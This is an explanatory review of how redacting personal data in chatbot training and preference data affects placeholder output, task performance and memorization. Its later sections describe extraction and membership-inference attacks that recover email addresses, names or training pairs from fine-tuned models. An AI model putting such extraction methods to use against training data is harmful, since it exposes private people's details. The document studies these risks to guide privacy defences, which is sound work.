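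The nearest comparison of placeholder forms is in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which trained three versions of a small T5 model on hospital notes. The first version's notes had typed placeholders such as [NAME], each treated as a single new token. The second's had the original, longer tags, and the third's had realistic invented values. On a test of extracting information from clinical notes, they scored 0.800, 0.803 and 0.802. The form made practically no difference there, but the test didn't involve writing letters to named people. Numbered placeholders might be safer than PERSON for chatbots, though this is untested, because predicting whether NAME_1 or NAME_2 comes next requires using the prompt, which favors copying.

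Later fine-tuning on unmasked conversations should make a model less likely to write placeholders, since each "Dear Dr. Marsh" in a target makes PERSON less likely. The clinical BERT results are mildly encouraging. Before each test, Alsentzer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 45,000 sentences with realistic names, and the remaining gaps ranged from nothing to 2.4 points. They don't report the gaps without that step, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning reduced them.

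Preference training could make placeholders more common or nearly eliminate them. Suppose the medical chatbot, which wrote placeholders in 35.7 percent of the relevant answers, is then trained with reinforcement learning at $\beta = 0.1$. If placeholder answers win 60 percent of the one-sided pairs used to train the reward model, the formula from the previous section raises their share to 97 percent. If they win 40 percent, their share falls to about 1 percent. Real training seldom changes the rate as much as the formula implies, but the starting rate here is high enough that even a modest effect would be noticeable.

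### Ways to prevent it

Several remedies follow from the mechanism. Furukawa and Oprea tested masking as a defense against leaks but didn't test any way of reducing its side effects, so these remedies are supported only by argument.

The most targeted is to leave placeholder tokens out of the penalty. Let $m_t$ be 0 for a token that belongs to a placeholder and 1 for any other token. The penalty becomes

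$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Standard SFT already ignores the user's tokens in this way, so the change is small. The chatbot would still learn the tone and layout of Daniel's email, but training wouldn't reward it for writing PERSON after "Dear Dr." Its earlier tendency to copy the name from the prompt would be more likely to survive. The fix is incomplete because the chatbot still learns to predict later tokens from text that includes the placeholder, so it learns what usually follows one. The developer also has to exclude every token of the placeholder. If the software splits DATE_TIME into three tokens and excludes only the first, training will still reward the other two.

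A cruder method is to filter out every example whose answer contains placeholders, so the model isn't trained to write them. Yu and colleagues went further with LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped every conversation with a masked name. Doing the same with data like Furukawa and Oprea's would also discard the original medical and legal answers, which contain few personal details. A developer could instead keep the conversation and switch off the penalty only for answers that contain placeholders.

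Both remedies depend on good detection. A filter would discard many answers only because Presidio mistook a drug dose for a date. Leaving the tokens out of the penalty would waste less, but the chatbot would get less training in writing doses.

Another option is to strip the placeholders from the text. *CURA* (2026), a study of risk prediction from hospital notes, removes long runs of the underscores that replace identifiers in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. That is reasonable for a model that only predicts risk. Stripping placeholders from a chatbot's target answers, however, would leave text like "Dear Dr. ," and teach the chatbot to write letters with missing names. Realistic substitutes avoid both missing names and placeholders, but they have a drawback that the next section examines.

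Developers can also block placeholders after training. If each placeholder is a single special token, as in the T5 experiment, the software that runs the chatbot can set that token's probability to zero. The chatbot then writes something else, which may be the right name or an invented one. Blocking PERSON as an ordinary word would be riskier, because programmers and database designers have legitimate uses for it.

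The service in *Redacting Personal Data* can restore the real values in a chatbot's answer only if the answer uses numbered placeholders. If the chatbot writes plain PERSON, the service's record of names doesn't show whether that means Daniel or Dr. Marsh. If Daniel uses the chatbot without the service, there is no record from which to restore the names. A chatbot trained on placeholders might still suit the service, since the masked prompts would look like the chatbot's training data.

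A developer can easily check any remedy by searching for placeholders, which are fixed strings, in a few hundred answers to prompts that supply a name, a date and a phone number. The developer should also run the same prompts on the chatbot as it was before fine-tuning. Many chatbots write "[Your Name]" when a user hasn't given one, and without this comparison the developer could mistake that ordinary template for an effect of redaction.

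## What masking costs in task performance, and whether realistic substitutes cost less

Redaction can reduce a model's skill, which is harder to notice than a stray placeholder in a chatbot's answer. The size of the loss depends mostly on the task. Redaction barely affects a model that judges whether a film review is positive, but it can ruin one that has to work out who did what. In the most direct comparison, surrogates (realistic invented values) did slightly better than placeholders, though they can also turn true statements into false ones.

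The studies below either fine-tuned models on text without preference votes or gave masked prompts to chatbots that were already trained. They therefore measure how much useful information redaction removes, not what a reward model would learn from the redacted data.

### Masking the training text, the test text or both

Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, ran the fullest early test. They used spaCy, a free language-processing toolkit, to replace names, places, organizations, dates, titles of works and other details with typed placeholders. They then fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, under three conditions. These are BART's scores, in percent:

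| Task | Original text throughout | Training and test text masked | Only test text masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Types of contract clause (LEDGAR) | 87.0 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| Topics of EU laws (EURLEX) | 66.3 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
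| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

The table leaves out a pronoun task on which BART scored 47.9 percent in every condition, about what guessing would give.

Across both models and all the tests, masking the training and test text lowered scores by about 2.2 points on average. Question answering accounts for two-thirds of that drop, and without it the average is 0.8 points. Masking only the test text lowered scores by 2.5 points on the same remaining tests. The sentiment scores barely changed even though spaCy had masked something in more than 80 percent of the reviews, presumably because words like "dull" matter more to sentiment than the director's name.

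### Why a mismatch costs more than the masking itself

Duplicate-question detection shows how a mismatch between training text and input text causes errors. Suppose the two questions are "How old is Serena Williams?" and "How old is Roger Federer?" With typed placeholders, both become "How old is NAME?" A model trained on original text has learned that identical questions are duplicates, so it will confidently label these two as duplicates. A model trained on masked text has seen many such pairs and can learn that a NAME in each question is weak evidence of a duplicate.

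Suppose 40 percent of the pairs that look identical after masking are duplicates. The model trained on original text calls them all duplicates, so it is right 40 percent of the time. The model trained on masked text can call them all different and be right 60 percent of the time. Neither can get them all right, because masking removes the names needed to tell which pairs are duplicates.

The drop in BART's scores on this task has the same two causes. Scores fell by 6.6 points when only the test text was masked, but by 1.9 points when the training text was masked too. Roughly 1.9 points of the drop came from the missing information, and the other 4.7 came from the mismatch between training and test text.

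Preference data create the opposite mismatch, since a developer trains on votes about masked conversations and users then type real names. Any public chatbot trained this way is an example, but Pal and colleagues left this combination out because they saw no real-world use for it.

*Effectiveness of Privacy-Preserving Algorithms for Large Language Models* (Sun, Suleiman and Ullah, 2024) is the nearest test of that direction. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to name a medical specialty from a list of keywords. They randomly swapped words for similar ones under a form of differential privacy, rather than masking PII. Accuracy was 88 percent with the original text. At the strictest privacy setting, it was 82 percent when they altered only the training text, 47 percent when they altered only the test text, and 61 percent when they altered both.

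At looser settings the three conditions were within a few points of each other, which could be noise with only about 300 test examples. The large gaps at the strictest setting make sense, though, because a model that has already learned ordinary language in pretraining can tolerate some damaged examples, and at test time it has all the information it needs. This is mildly encouraging for redacted preference data, but a model that only picks a specialty can't make errors such as writing PERSON in a letter.

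### When the masked detail is the answer

Training on masked text didn't help with SQuAD, a task in which a model has to find the words in a passage that answer a question. BART scored 2.5 points lower with this training than without it, and GPT-2 scored 48.7 either way. The answers are often names, places or dates. If a passage mentions four people and each name is replaced with NAME, training on masked text won't help the model work out who married whom.

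Pal and colleagues found much larger losses when they prompted bigger models without fine-tuning them. The worked examples in the prompts contained original text, so this was the mismatch condition again. They also tried masking only the types of detail that a task didn't depend on. These are the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of their three models:

| Task | Original | All types masked | Some types masked | Types masked in the limited version |
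|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.9 | 44.6 | 90.1 | Names, places, organizations |
| Working out dates | 92.8 | 40.6 | 86.3 | Names |
| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 92.1 | 54.2 | 79.3 | Names, places, organizations |
| Tracking swaps among seven people | 100.0 | 4.8 | 93.0 | Places, organizations, dates |

Task performance depends more on what the software masks than on how often it masks something. Masking put at least one placeholder in 91 percent of a set of questions about causes, yet Claude's score fell only from 69 to 63 percent. The mathematics problems are nearly as easy without names as with them, so most of the drop in performance there must have come from masking other values.

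A score of 4.8 percent on the swapping task is below the 14 percent expected from picking one of seven options at random. GPT-4o scored zero. In the paper's examples, both models decline to answer, citing missing information, and the benchmark counts this as wrong. Mistral 7B instead invented values for the placeholders, reasoned from them and sometimes reached the right option. This makes its losses on several tasks look smaller, although a user would usually be better off with the refusal.

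Pal and colleagues suggest repairing a redacted dataset by dropping the most heavily masked records. Scores on SQuAD and GSM8K rose when they did this, but the dropped records were test questions, so the remaining test was easier. Dropping the most heavily masked records from a preference dataset would be a milder form of record exclusion, with the same uneven losses.

### A later test, with numbered placeholders

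In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) repeated the prompting experiment with five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. They used numbered placeholders, such as LOC-1 for London and LOC-2 for Berlin, and put the original values back into the answers before scoring them. All five models date from 2024, and no comparable test of current models appears to exist.

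GPT-4o mini's score changed by 8 points or less on ten of the benchmarks. On RGB, which asks questions about retrieved documents, it fell from 80 to 32 percent, and the other four models lost between 22 and 44 points. The large drop is surprising because a model could in principle copy a placeholder such as LOC-7 from a document and let the software restore the place name. Deußer and colleagues think the placeholders disrupt the way models combine information from several documents. Imperfect detection may also have contributed, since their detector finds a little over 91 percent of the details it should. If it masks a name in a document but misses it in the question, the model can no longer match the two.

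Masking lowered the average score of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters by 6.9 points and that of the much weaker Teuken-7B by 2.3. The paper concludes that more capable models lose more, but as a share of the original average the losses were similar, at about 10 and 8 percent. Teuken had fewer points to lose, with scores at or near zero on two benchmarks. More than half of Qwen's loss came from RGB alone.

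Some of the measured drop in performance comes from masking information that wasn't personal. In one question about a solar eclipse, the detector replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders, and the model then chose the wrong option. In another question, the detector removed the two exchange rates that showed whether the euro had risen. The scoring also adds noise. In one published example, option A received full marks when the reference answer was C, and in another, a correct answer in the wrong format received zero.

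The same study compares five replacement methods on three benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini. The results are clearest for MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. A typical MuSR problem mentions entities such as people and places 67 times but has only about nine distinct ones, so a reader must tell them apart but doesn't need to know who they are. The model scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with typed placeholders and 0.52 with a generic mask. On the original text, it scored 0.73 in this comparison and 0.70 in the study's main results, so numbered placeholders preserved nearly all of its performance. Telling the model that its prompt had been anonymized made no consistent difference.

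People who vote on replies judge whether they are helpful and well written, which benchmarks with fixed answers can't measure. In the *LLM-Redactor* experiment, the preference for answers to unredacted prompts held when the judge model and the answering model came from different families, but that check covered only 20 prompts. No equivalent test with human judges appears to exist.

### How surrogates work

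If most of the harm comes from unfamiliar tokens and indistinguishable people, surrogates should help with both, provided the software records which invented value stands for which original. *SHIELD* (2026), a collection of real clinical notes with invented identifiers, is a careful example. It replaces each name with another of the same form. It moves every date in one patient's notes by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so an operation ten days after a diagnosis is still ten days after it. It encrypts record numbers with a method that keeps their length and character pattern.

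In a preference pair, that record has to cover the prompt and both answers. If the software handles the three texts separately, Daniel's prompt may ask for an email to Dr. Lindgren while the winning answer greets Dr. Osei and the losing one greets Dr. Varga. Both answers now use the wrong name, and DPO would raise the probability of the one that greets Dr. Osei. Inconsistent surrogates therefore train the chatbot to ignore the name in the prompt, whereas placeholders without consistent numbers only hide Daniel's reason for voting.

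Even consistent surrogates can clash with the rest of a text. A shift of 90 days would move Daniel's appointment from March 14 to June 12, while the prompt still mentions that it's lambing season. In a medical question that Deußer and colleagues reproduce, the software replaced "his wife" with "Azalea Kahler," so the text no longer shows that the couple trying to have a child are married.

### Surrogates against placeholders

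*Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (Yermilov, Raheja and Chernodub, 2023) makes the most direct comparison between masking and realistic substitutes. The researchers detected people, places and organizations with two programs, spaCy and FLAIR, and replaced them with either numbered placeholders or real-world names from Wikidata, a public database. Substitutes for people's names matched the originals in gender and language of origin. The researchers then trained BART to summarize news and BERT to classify film reviews. They appear to have altered only the training text, which would make this a test of the mismatch between training and test text that matters for redacted chat data.

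| Training text | Summaries, spaCy | Summaries, FLAIR | Reviews, spaCy | Reviews, FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.82 | 42.82 | 88.42 | 88.42 |
| Numbered placeholders | 41.59 | 39.05 | 87.65 | 87.88 |
| Surrogates | 41.93 | 40.25 | 88.06 | 88.14 |

The summary scores are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with a reference. Surrogates did better in all four comparisons, but by at most 1.2 points. The differences on film reviews are so small that another training run might reverse them. A wrong name would barely change a ROUGE-1 or BLEU score.

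The choice of detector affected summary quality more than the choice between placeholders and surrogates did. On a separate test, FLAIR missed 2.5 percent of people's names and spaCy missed 23 percent. FLAIR therefore changed more of the training text, and the resulting summaries were worse. A redaction method can appear to harm performance less just because it leaves more of the original text unchanged.

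The same problem affects the evidence from customer-service conversations. Gardiner, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, fine-tuned models on calls anonymized with Google's detector. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) reports that this preserved performance. But when Albanese and colleagues tested that detector on more than 10,000 other customer-service conversations, it caught only 65 percent of the personal details.

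Their own experiment includes a comparison of deletion and surrogates using the same detector, which flagged 98 percent of the personal details. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 26 percent of questions about names and similar details when the software deleted the flagged words, and 75 percent when it replaced them with surrogates. The test covered only 50 conversations. The researchers also converted surrogates back to the original values before scoring, which they couldn't do with deleted words, so much of the advantage may come from keeping a record of the replacements. Numbered placeholders would allow that too.

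In a second test, which didn't depend on restoring anything, Albanese and colleagues trained BERT to predict each original conversation's sentiment score from its redacted version. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average error was 0.417 with deletion and 0.055 with surrogates. The detector in this comparison flags any word to which a language model assigns a low probability, so deletion probably also removed a lot of ordinary vocabulary. With surrogates chosen by a 20-billion-parameter language model, the error was 0.029 and the method detected 99 percent of personal details. The study doesn't report the error for unredacted text, so its results rank the methods but don't show how much the best one increases the error.

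Other comparisons show almost no difference. *Cloaked Classifiers* (2024), a study of sensitive classification tasks, reports average scores over five training runs on English text of 65.46 for its own pseudonymization method and 65.55 for the best automatic alternative. The pattern was different for French. In *KLUE* (2021), Park, Han and colleagues replaced personal information in the text used to pretrain Korean language models and saw minimal effects on later tasks.

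*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) cites a similar result for Swedish clinical text, but cautions that finding no loss on a task may mean that surrogates preserve the useful information, or only that the task never depended on the few words that changed. The paper also describes a 2010 experiment in which a program trained to find identifiers in real medical records had a recall of 0.978 on real records but 0.816 on records with surrogates.

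### False facts about public figures

Yermilov and colleagues point out that the United States has never had a president named John Smith. Suppose a user asks who signed the Emancipation Proclamation and prefers the answer "Abraham Lincoln" to "Ulysses Grant." Consistent surrogates might turn these into "John Smith" and "Peter Hale." The pair still has the right label, but DPO would train the chatbot to say that John Smith signed the proclamation. Masking would instead produce "NAME signed it," which is useless as an answer but makes no false claim about a named person, and a developer can find it by searching for NAME.

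Replacing place names causes the same problem. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a question about Chicago's population that becomes one about Los Angeles. In a live service, the chatbot would look up the wrong city. In stored preference data, both answers already contain Chicago's population, so replacing the city name consistently would attach that number to Los Angeles in both.

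One way to avoid this is to leave public figures' names unmasked. Park and colleagues didn't count these names as personal information, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to mark only private people. The software then has to distinguish public figures from private people, but a novelist and somebody's doctor can have the same name.

### A missed name among invented ones

Surrogates have a clear privacy advantage over placeholders because they make it harder to tell which names the detector missed. Suppose a dataset mentions 100 people and the detector misses 10. Replacing the other 90 names with placeholders would show a reader that every remaining name is real, whereas with surrogates, a name picked at random has only a 10 percent chance of being real.

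The protection depends on the quality of the surrogates. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* cites evidence that poor ones can help an attacker tell real names from invented ones. Yermilov and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish altered news stories from originals. It scored 98 out of 100 when the software had picked replacement names from a database, and 75 when ChatGPT had chosen names to suit the context. The classifier judged whole stories, so these scores don't show that anyone could pick out a particular real name. ChatGPT's more natural text also led to worse summaries than numbered placeholders did, with a ROUGE-1 score of 38.62.

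A real name that readers can't recognize as real is still in the training data, and a model can memorize it. A missed name can also corrupt the comparison. If the detector replaces "Marsh" with "Lindgren" in Daniel's prompt but misses "Marsh" in answer A, the winning email appears to greet the wrong doctor. With 90 percent recall and independent errors, a name that occurs once in the prompt and once in the answer would be mismatched 18 percent of the time. Replacing every copy of any name the detector finds would prevent most of these mismatches.

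### Replacing only what the answer doesn't need

Serenari and Lee's system, LOPSIDED, is designed to replace only the personal details that don't affect the answer. In a question about the population of Chicago, for example, it should leave the city's name unchanged. A 2-billion-parameter model on the user's device makes the replacements. LOPSIDED then sends the altered prompt to a remote chatbot and restores the original values in the reply.

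Three graduate students labeled 1,195 names and other entities in 866 real ChatGPT prompts. An entity counted as relevant if replacing it would change the prompt's meaning or noticeably affect the answer. By majority vote, 63 percent of the entities were relevant. The rate was 92 percent for cities and countries but only 39 percent for people. The students agreed about three-quarters of the time, so relevance is partly a matter of judgment.

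GPT-4o mini then rated the chatbot's replies, which averaged 9.19 with LOPSIDED, 8.17 with a fine-tuned system that tries to replace everything, and 7.29 with Presidio plus restoration. Replies to unaltered prompts scored 9.32. LOPSIDED also wrongly replaced a fifth as many relevant details. Its reported privacy error of 8 percent counts only the details it was supposed to replace. By design, it leaves the relevant 63 percent of details in the prompt, so its high rating is partly due to hiding less.

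*Need to Know* (2026) proposes a similar standard for rewritten prompts. Its judge receives a list of the details an answer depends on and lowers the usefulness score if the rewriting damages them. A preference dataset would instead need a list of the details that affected the vote. In Daniel's pair, the doctor's name belongs on that list, but replacing it with the same surrogate throughout is safe because the chatbot only has to repeat the name. Replacing the city in a question about population isn't safe, because the answer depends on facts about that city. Nobody appears to have tested selective replacement on votes.

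The studies used different models and tests, so the costs below aren't directly comparable between rows.

| Method | Measured cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 26% of questions about personal details answered correctly, against 75% with surrogates | The information is gone and can't be restored |
| Generic mask | MuSR score falls from 0.73 to 0.52 | People, places and dates all look alike |
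| Typed placeholder | About 1 point on most tasks after matched training, but 17 points for BART on SQuAD | Everyone becomes the same NAME |
| Numbered placeholder | 1.2 to 3.8 points on summaries; 48 points for GPT-4o mini on RGB | Facts about a particular person or place are lost |
| Surrogate from a database | 0.9 to 2.6 points on summaries | True statements become false ones that are hard to find |
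| Selective replacement | Judge's rating falls from 9.32 to 9.19 | Much of the personal information stays |

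## What fine-tuned models memorize at each training stage

Developers redact training text partly because a model may repeat the personal details in it. That risk depends on how they use the text. SFT on answers that contain personal details makes some of those details recoverable. After DPO, it is easy to tell which preference pairs the model was trained on, but it is less clear whether anyone could recover a phone number from the chatbot. When the text is used to train a reward model, almost nothing from it reaches the chatbot. These findings all come from experiments on unredacted text, though researchers invented many of the personal details in it.

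### How researchers measure memorization

In an extraction test, a researcher gives the model some text and checks whether it continues with a detail from the training data. Szep and colleagues give the model the 50 tokens just before a person's name in a training document, and count a success if it writes that name next. This is a true-prefix attack, which assumes that the attacker already has most of the document. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker knows only a person's name and sometimes a few other facts, and gets up to 50 guesses at the person's email address, city or date of birth.

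A correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorized anything. People often build email addresses from their names, so a model that has never seen Daniel's address might still guess it. Furukawa and Oprea therefore run the same attack on the base model, before fine-tuning, and subtract the base model's correct guesses. They also leave out New York and Los Angeles, because the base model named those cities for nearly every person.

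*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) defines memorization with a similar comparison. An example counts as memorized only if the trained model reproduces it with edits to at most 10 percent of the text, and a control model that never trained on it does not. The control model helps exclude completions that any competent model would produce without having seen the example, such as closing the parenthesis after "range(10".

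In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This reveals less than extraction, since someone who has Daniel's email would learn only whether it was in the training data. That can still be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset is a patient at one clinic.

The usual score for an attack is the AUROC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The AUROC doesn't measure how many people an attacker would wrongly flag when searching for one person among thousands.

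Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can help show whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds little evidence of this in tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts correctly, since the base model usually predicts them well too. The clearest evidence comes from tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong but assigns a higher probability than the base model does. Names and phone numbers are hard to predict, so they probably provide some of the strongest evidence that a text was used.

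### Personal details in the answers

Furukawa and Oprea put their invented users' details in the answers, which SFT trains a chatbot to reproduce. The table shows how often the attacker recovered an email address from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 within five guesses, using the medical conversations.

| What the attacker knows | Base model | After SFT | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2.5% | 4.6% | 2.1 |
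| Name and a summary of symptoms | 2.3% | 7.1% | 4.8 |
| Name and the redacted conversation | 0.7% | 7.4% | 6.7 |

An attacker given 1,000 names and no other information would recover about 46 addresses, compared with about 25 from a model that had never seen the data. On the legal conversations, the increase ranged from 1.8 to 5.8 points.

The increase is more than three times as large when the attacker has the redacted conversation as when the attacker has only the name. This is a risk for any organization that publishes a redacted dataset but trains on the original. A reader who works out that a published record is about the only vet in Ashcombe could use its wording to prompt the model for the redacted details.

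The risk varies with the type of detail. Fine-tuning on the medical data raised the share of cities an attacker could recover in 50 guesses by 4.7 to 14.7 percentage points. Dates of birth were much safer. The attacker found only 2.6 percent of them in 50 guesses, even with the redacted conversation. Someone who knew a person's exact age on a given day could do better without the model, because 50 random dates from the one-year range that fits that age would include the date of birth about 14 percent of the time.

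These figures depend on the attack as well as the model. The researchers' search method keeps unlikely beginnings for longer, in case they lead to likely complete answers. With only a name and 50 guesses, it recovered 15.9 percent of the medical email addresses, while a standard search of the same model recovered 10.1 percent. A better method might recover more. However, this attack needs the model's probabilities for possible next tokens, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

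Larger models leaked more after fine-tuning. When an attacker had a summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the rate at which they recovered email addresses within five guesses by 0.61 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but raised it by 4.78 points in the 7-billion model and 13.84 points in the 14-billion model. All three used the same training settings, so the trend may partly reflect how well those settings suited each size. A Llama model similar in size to the 7-billion Qwen model leaked about as much, and a DeepSeek model leaked much less.

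Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its programming interface. An attacker with only a name recovered 4.5 percent of email addresses within five guesses, up from 3.2 percent before fine-tuning, and 13.2 percent within 50, up from 5.5 percent. Hiding a model's weights therefore doesn't prevent this kind of attack. Google's interface reveals only the 20 most likely next tokens, which limits the search, so these results can't show whether leakage keeps growing with size.

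### Personal details only in the prompts

Daniel's phone number is in both his prompt and answer A. SFT doesn't penalize a chatbot for failing to predict the prompt, so details that appear only in the prompt should have a weaker effect. Szep and colleagues tested this with tasks whose target answers contain no personal details, such as writing a follow-up plan from a hospital discharge summary. They had 26,306 real summaries in German.

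The table shows how many patients' and other people's names each model completed correctly when given the preceding text and the first letter. The number of distinct names is in parentheses.

| Model | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
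| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

When given the first letter, three of the seven models completed more distinct names after fine-tuning, by seven at most. One model's count didn't change, and the other three completed fewer. The largest Gemma model completed 90 names correctly before it was fine-tuned on any summaries. Without the first letter, no model completed more than 51 names, and fine-tuning changed the count by 11 at most. Most of the correct completions therefore look like good guesses.

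The fine-tuned model gave the correct names much higher probabilities than the base model did, though it seldom ranked them first. Some of that increase could come from learning the general patterns of German hospital letters, including what kinds of names appear in them and where.

Furukawa and Oprea found that memorization grew with model size, but Szep and colleagues' results don't show this. One possible reason is that the details appeared in different places in the two studies. Another is that Szep and colleagues trained small add-on modules, while Furukawa and Oprea updated every parameter. When Szep and colleagues made the modules eight times larger, the total number of names recovered stayed the same, but the number of distinct names rose.

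### Repetition explains less than expected

Earlier research on pretraining found that models memorize repeated text more often, which suggests that a developer could reduce the risk by deleting duplicates, but that may not be enough for fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues compared how often each name appeared in the discharge summaries with how often they could extract it from the smallest Llama model. Frequency explained less than 24 percent of the variation in extractions, and on their trend line, 100 more mentions of a name correspond to only about five more extractions.

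Context seems to matter too. Some of the most frequent names were in document headers, which were irrelevant to the task, and the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Furukawa and Oprea also found no consistent effect of repetition. However, no detail in their data occurred more than about ten times, whereas earlier studies included text that appeared up to 100 times.

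The language of the training documents made a modest difference. Szep and colleagues trained a model on synthetic financial documents in seven languages and extracted more from those in English and Spanish than from those in German, Italian and Swedish, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points. The pattern held across three training runs.

### Memorization without exact copying

Extraction tests usually look for exact or nearly exact copies of training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests miss most of what a model retains. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, only the marker that opens a user's turn. Developers usually introduce such markers after pretraining, so the model continued with text that resembled its SFT data, beginning with an invented user message. They then searched the 939,000 SFT examples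 for the closest match to each output.

In one case, the model reproduced a math question and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The output and the original scored 0.70 out of 1 on a character-by-character comparison, well below the usual 0.9 cutoff for memorization, but 0.99 on a comparison of their meanings. The researchers estimate that matching characters would undercount the extracted data by a factor of at least ten.

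Their measure suits their concern that competitors could copy valuable training data, but it would be misleading for phone numbers. An email identical to Daniel's except for a different number would score very high and reveal nothing about how to reach him. The measure is more useful for indirect identifiers, because a paraphrase can expose them as well as an exact copy can. If a chatbot wrote about "Ashcombe's sole veterinarian," a search for Daniel's exact words would miss it, but his neighbors would know who it was.

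The attack by Barbero and colleagues produces text in the user's part of the conversation, so developers can't assume that only the answers are at risk. But it requires control over the markers around a message, which companies that run closed chatbots don't give their users. Barbero and colleagues also didn't look for personal information or try to extract OLMo 2's 378,000 DPO examples.

### What reinforcement learning keeps and adds

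Pappu and colleagues published the first detailed study of memorization across the stages of RLHF. They trained a small Gemini model to complete Python code. Their test data included 1,489 examples with invented file paths that looked like personal information, such as a folder named after Megan Collins. Each of the 100 different paths appeared in about 15 examples.

The researchers put the same data into different stages and measured how much the final model reproduced:

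| Use of the test data | Ordinary code memorized | Personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |

A reward model conveys facts poorly because it passes on only scores. If it had memorized Daniel's seven-digit phone number and scored it highly, the chatbot would still have to write the number by chance to earn the reward, and random digits would match it about once in ten million tries. Pappu and colleagues tested something close to this by training a reward model only to favor the personal file paths and then letting the chatbot move far from its starting point. They still found no clear case of memorization.

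Reward models do pass on habits. In another run, the chatbot ended up writing only "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. The researchers think this happened because they had labeled all the ordinary code examples as good, and 40 to 50 percent of the lines in those examples were comments. A reward model could spread a placeholder in the same way, though it can't spread a phone number.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably erase what a model memorized earlier. Of 319 ordinary code examples memorized during fine-tuning, between 43 and 47 percent remained memorized afterward. The result for personal file paths depended on the KL coefficient, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting version. The model reproduced 54.8 percent of the paths before reinforcement learning, and afterward it reproduced the same share with a coefficient of 0.5, 46.8 percent with 0.1 and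 12.6 percent with 0.005. A developer could lower the coefficient to remove more memorized data, but that also makes failures such as the endless "#" more likely.

The chatbot can also memorize the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues found that it reproduced fewer than 0.5 percent of them, even after 70 passes through the data with the lowest coefficient. The rate stayed below 1 percent in larger models and on ordinary English text.

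Barbero and colleagues give a reason not to treat this risk as zero. They sampled 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning on public math problems, and found some of the training questions word for word. For some questions, reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the model producing them from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. This surprised the researchers because the training rewards good answers, not predicting the questions, and they don't know the cause. They don't report how many questions they recovered word for word. A rate below 0.5 percent could still produce almost 500 copies from 100,000 prompts, so their finding is compatible with Pappu and colleagues' results.

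### What direct preference training reveals

DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer, so the chatbot could memorize specific text from it. Pappu and colleagues tested a similar method, identity preference optimization (IPO), on two Gemma models. The models memorized 18.2 and 19.5 percent of the ordinary code examples, about as much as the Gemini model did with direct fine-tuning. But they reproduced only 0.6 percent of the personal file paths, compared with 50 percent after direct fine-tuning.

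Pappu and colleagues conclude that direct preference training is riskier than using a reward model. Their results support this strongly for ordinary code but barely for personal details, and they don't explain the difference. The comparison also changes the model along with the training method, since they used Gemma models for IPO and Gemini for the other methods.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, studied membership inference on DPO itself. Their attack, PREMIA, compares the trained chatbot with its starting version. In the notation of the DPO formula, the score for a pair is

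$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Suppose training makes answer A 1.5 times as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The score for Daniel's pair is then 1.5 − 0.5, or 1. For a similar pair outside the training data, the factors might be 1.1 and 0.9, which gives a score of 0.2. The attack works well on DPO because DPO trains the chatbot to increase almost exactly this score for the pairs in its training data.

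The researchers tested Mistral 7B on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, where users vote on answers to technical questions. These are the AUROC scores:

| Training method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Whole pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
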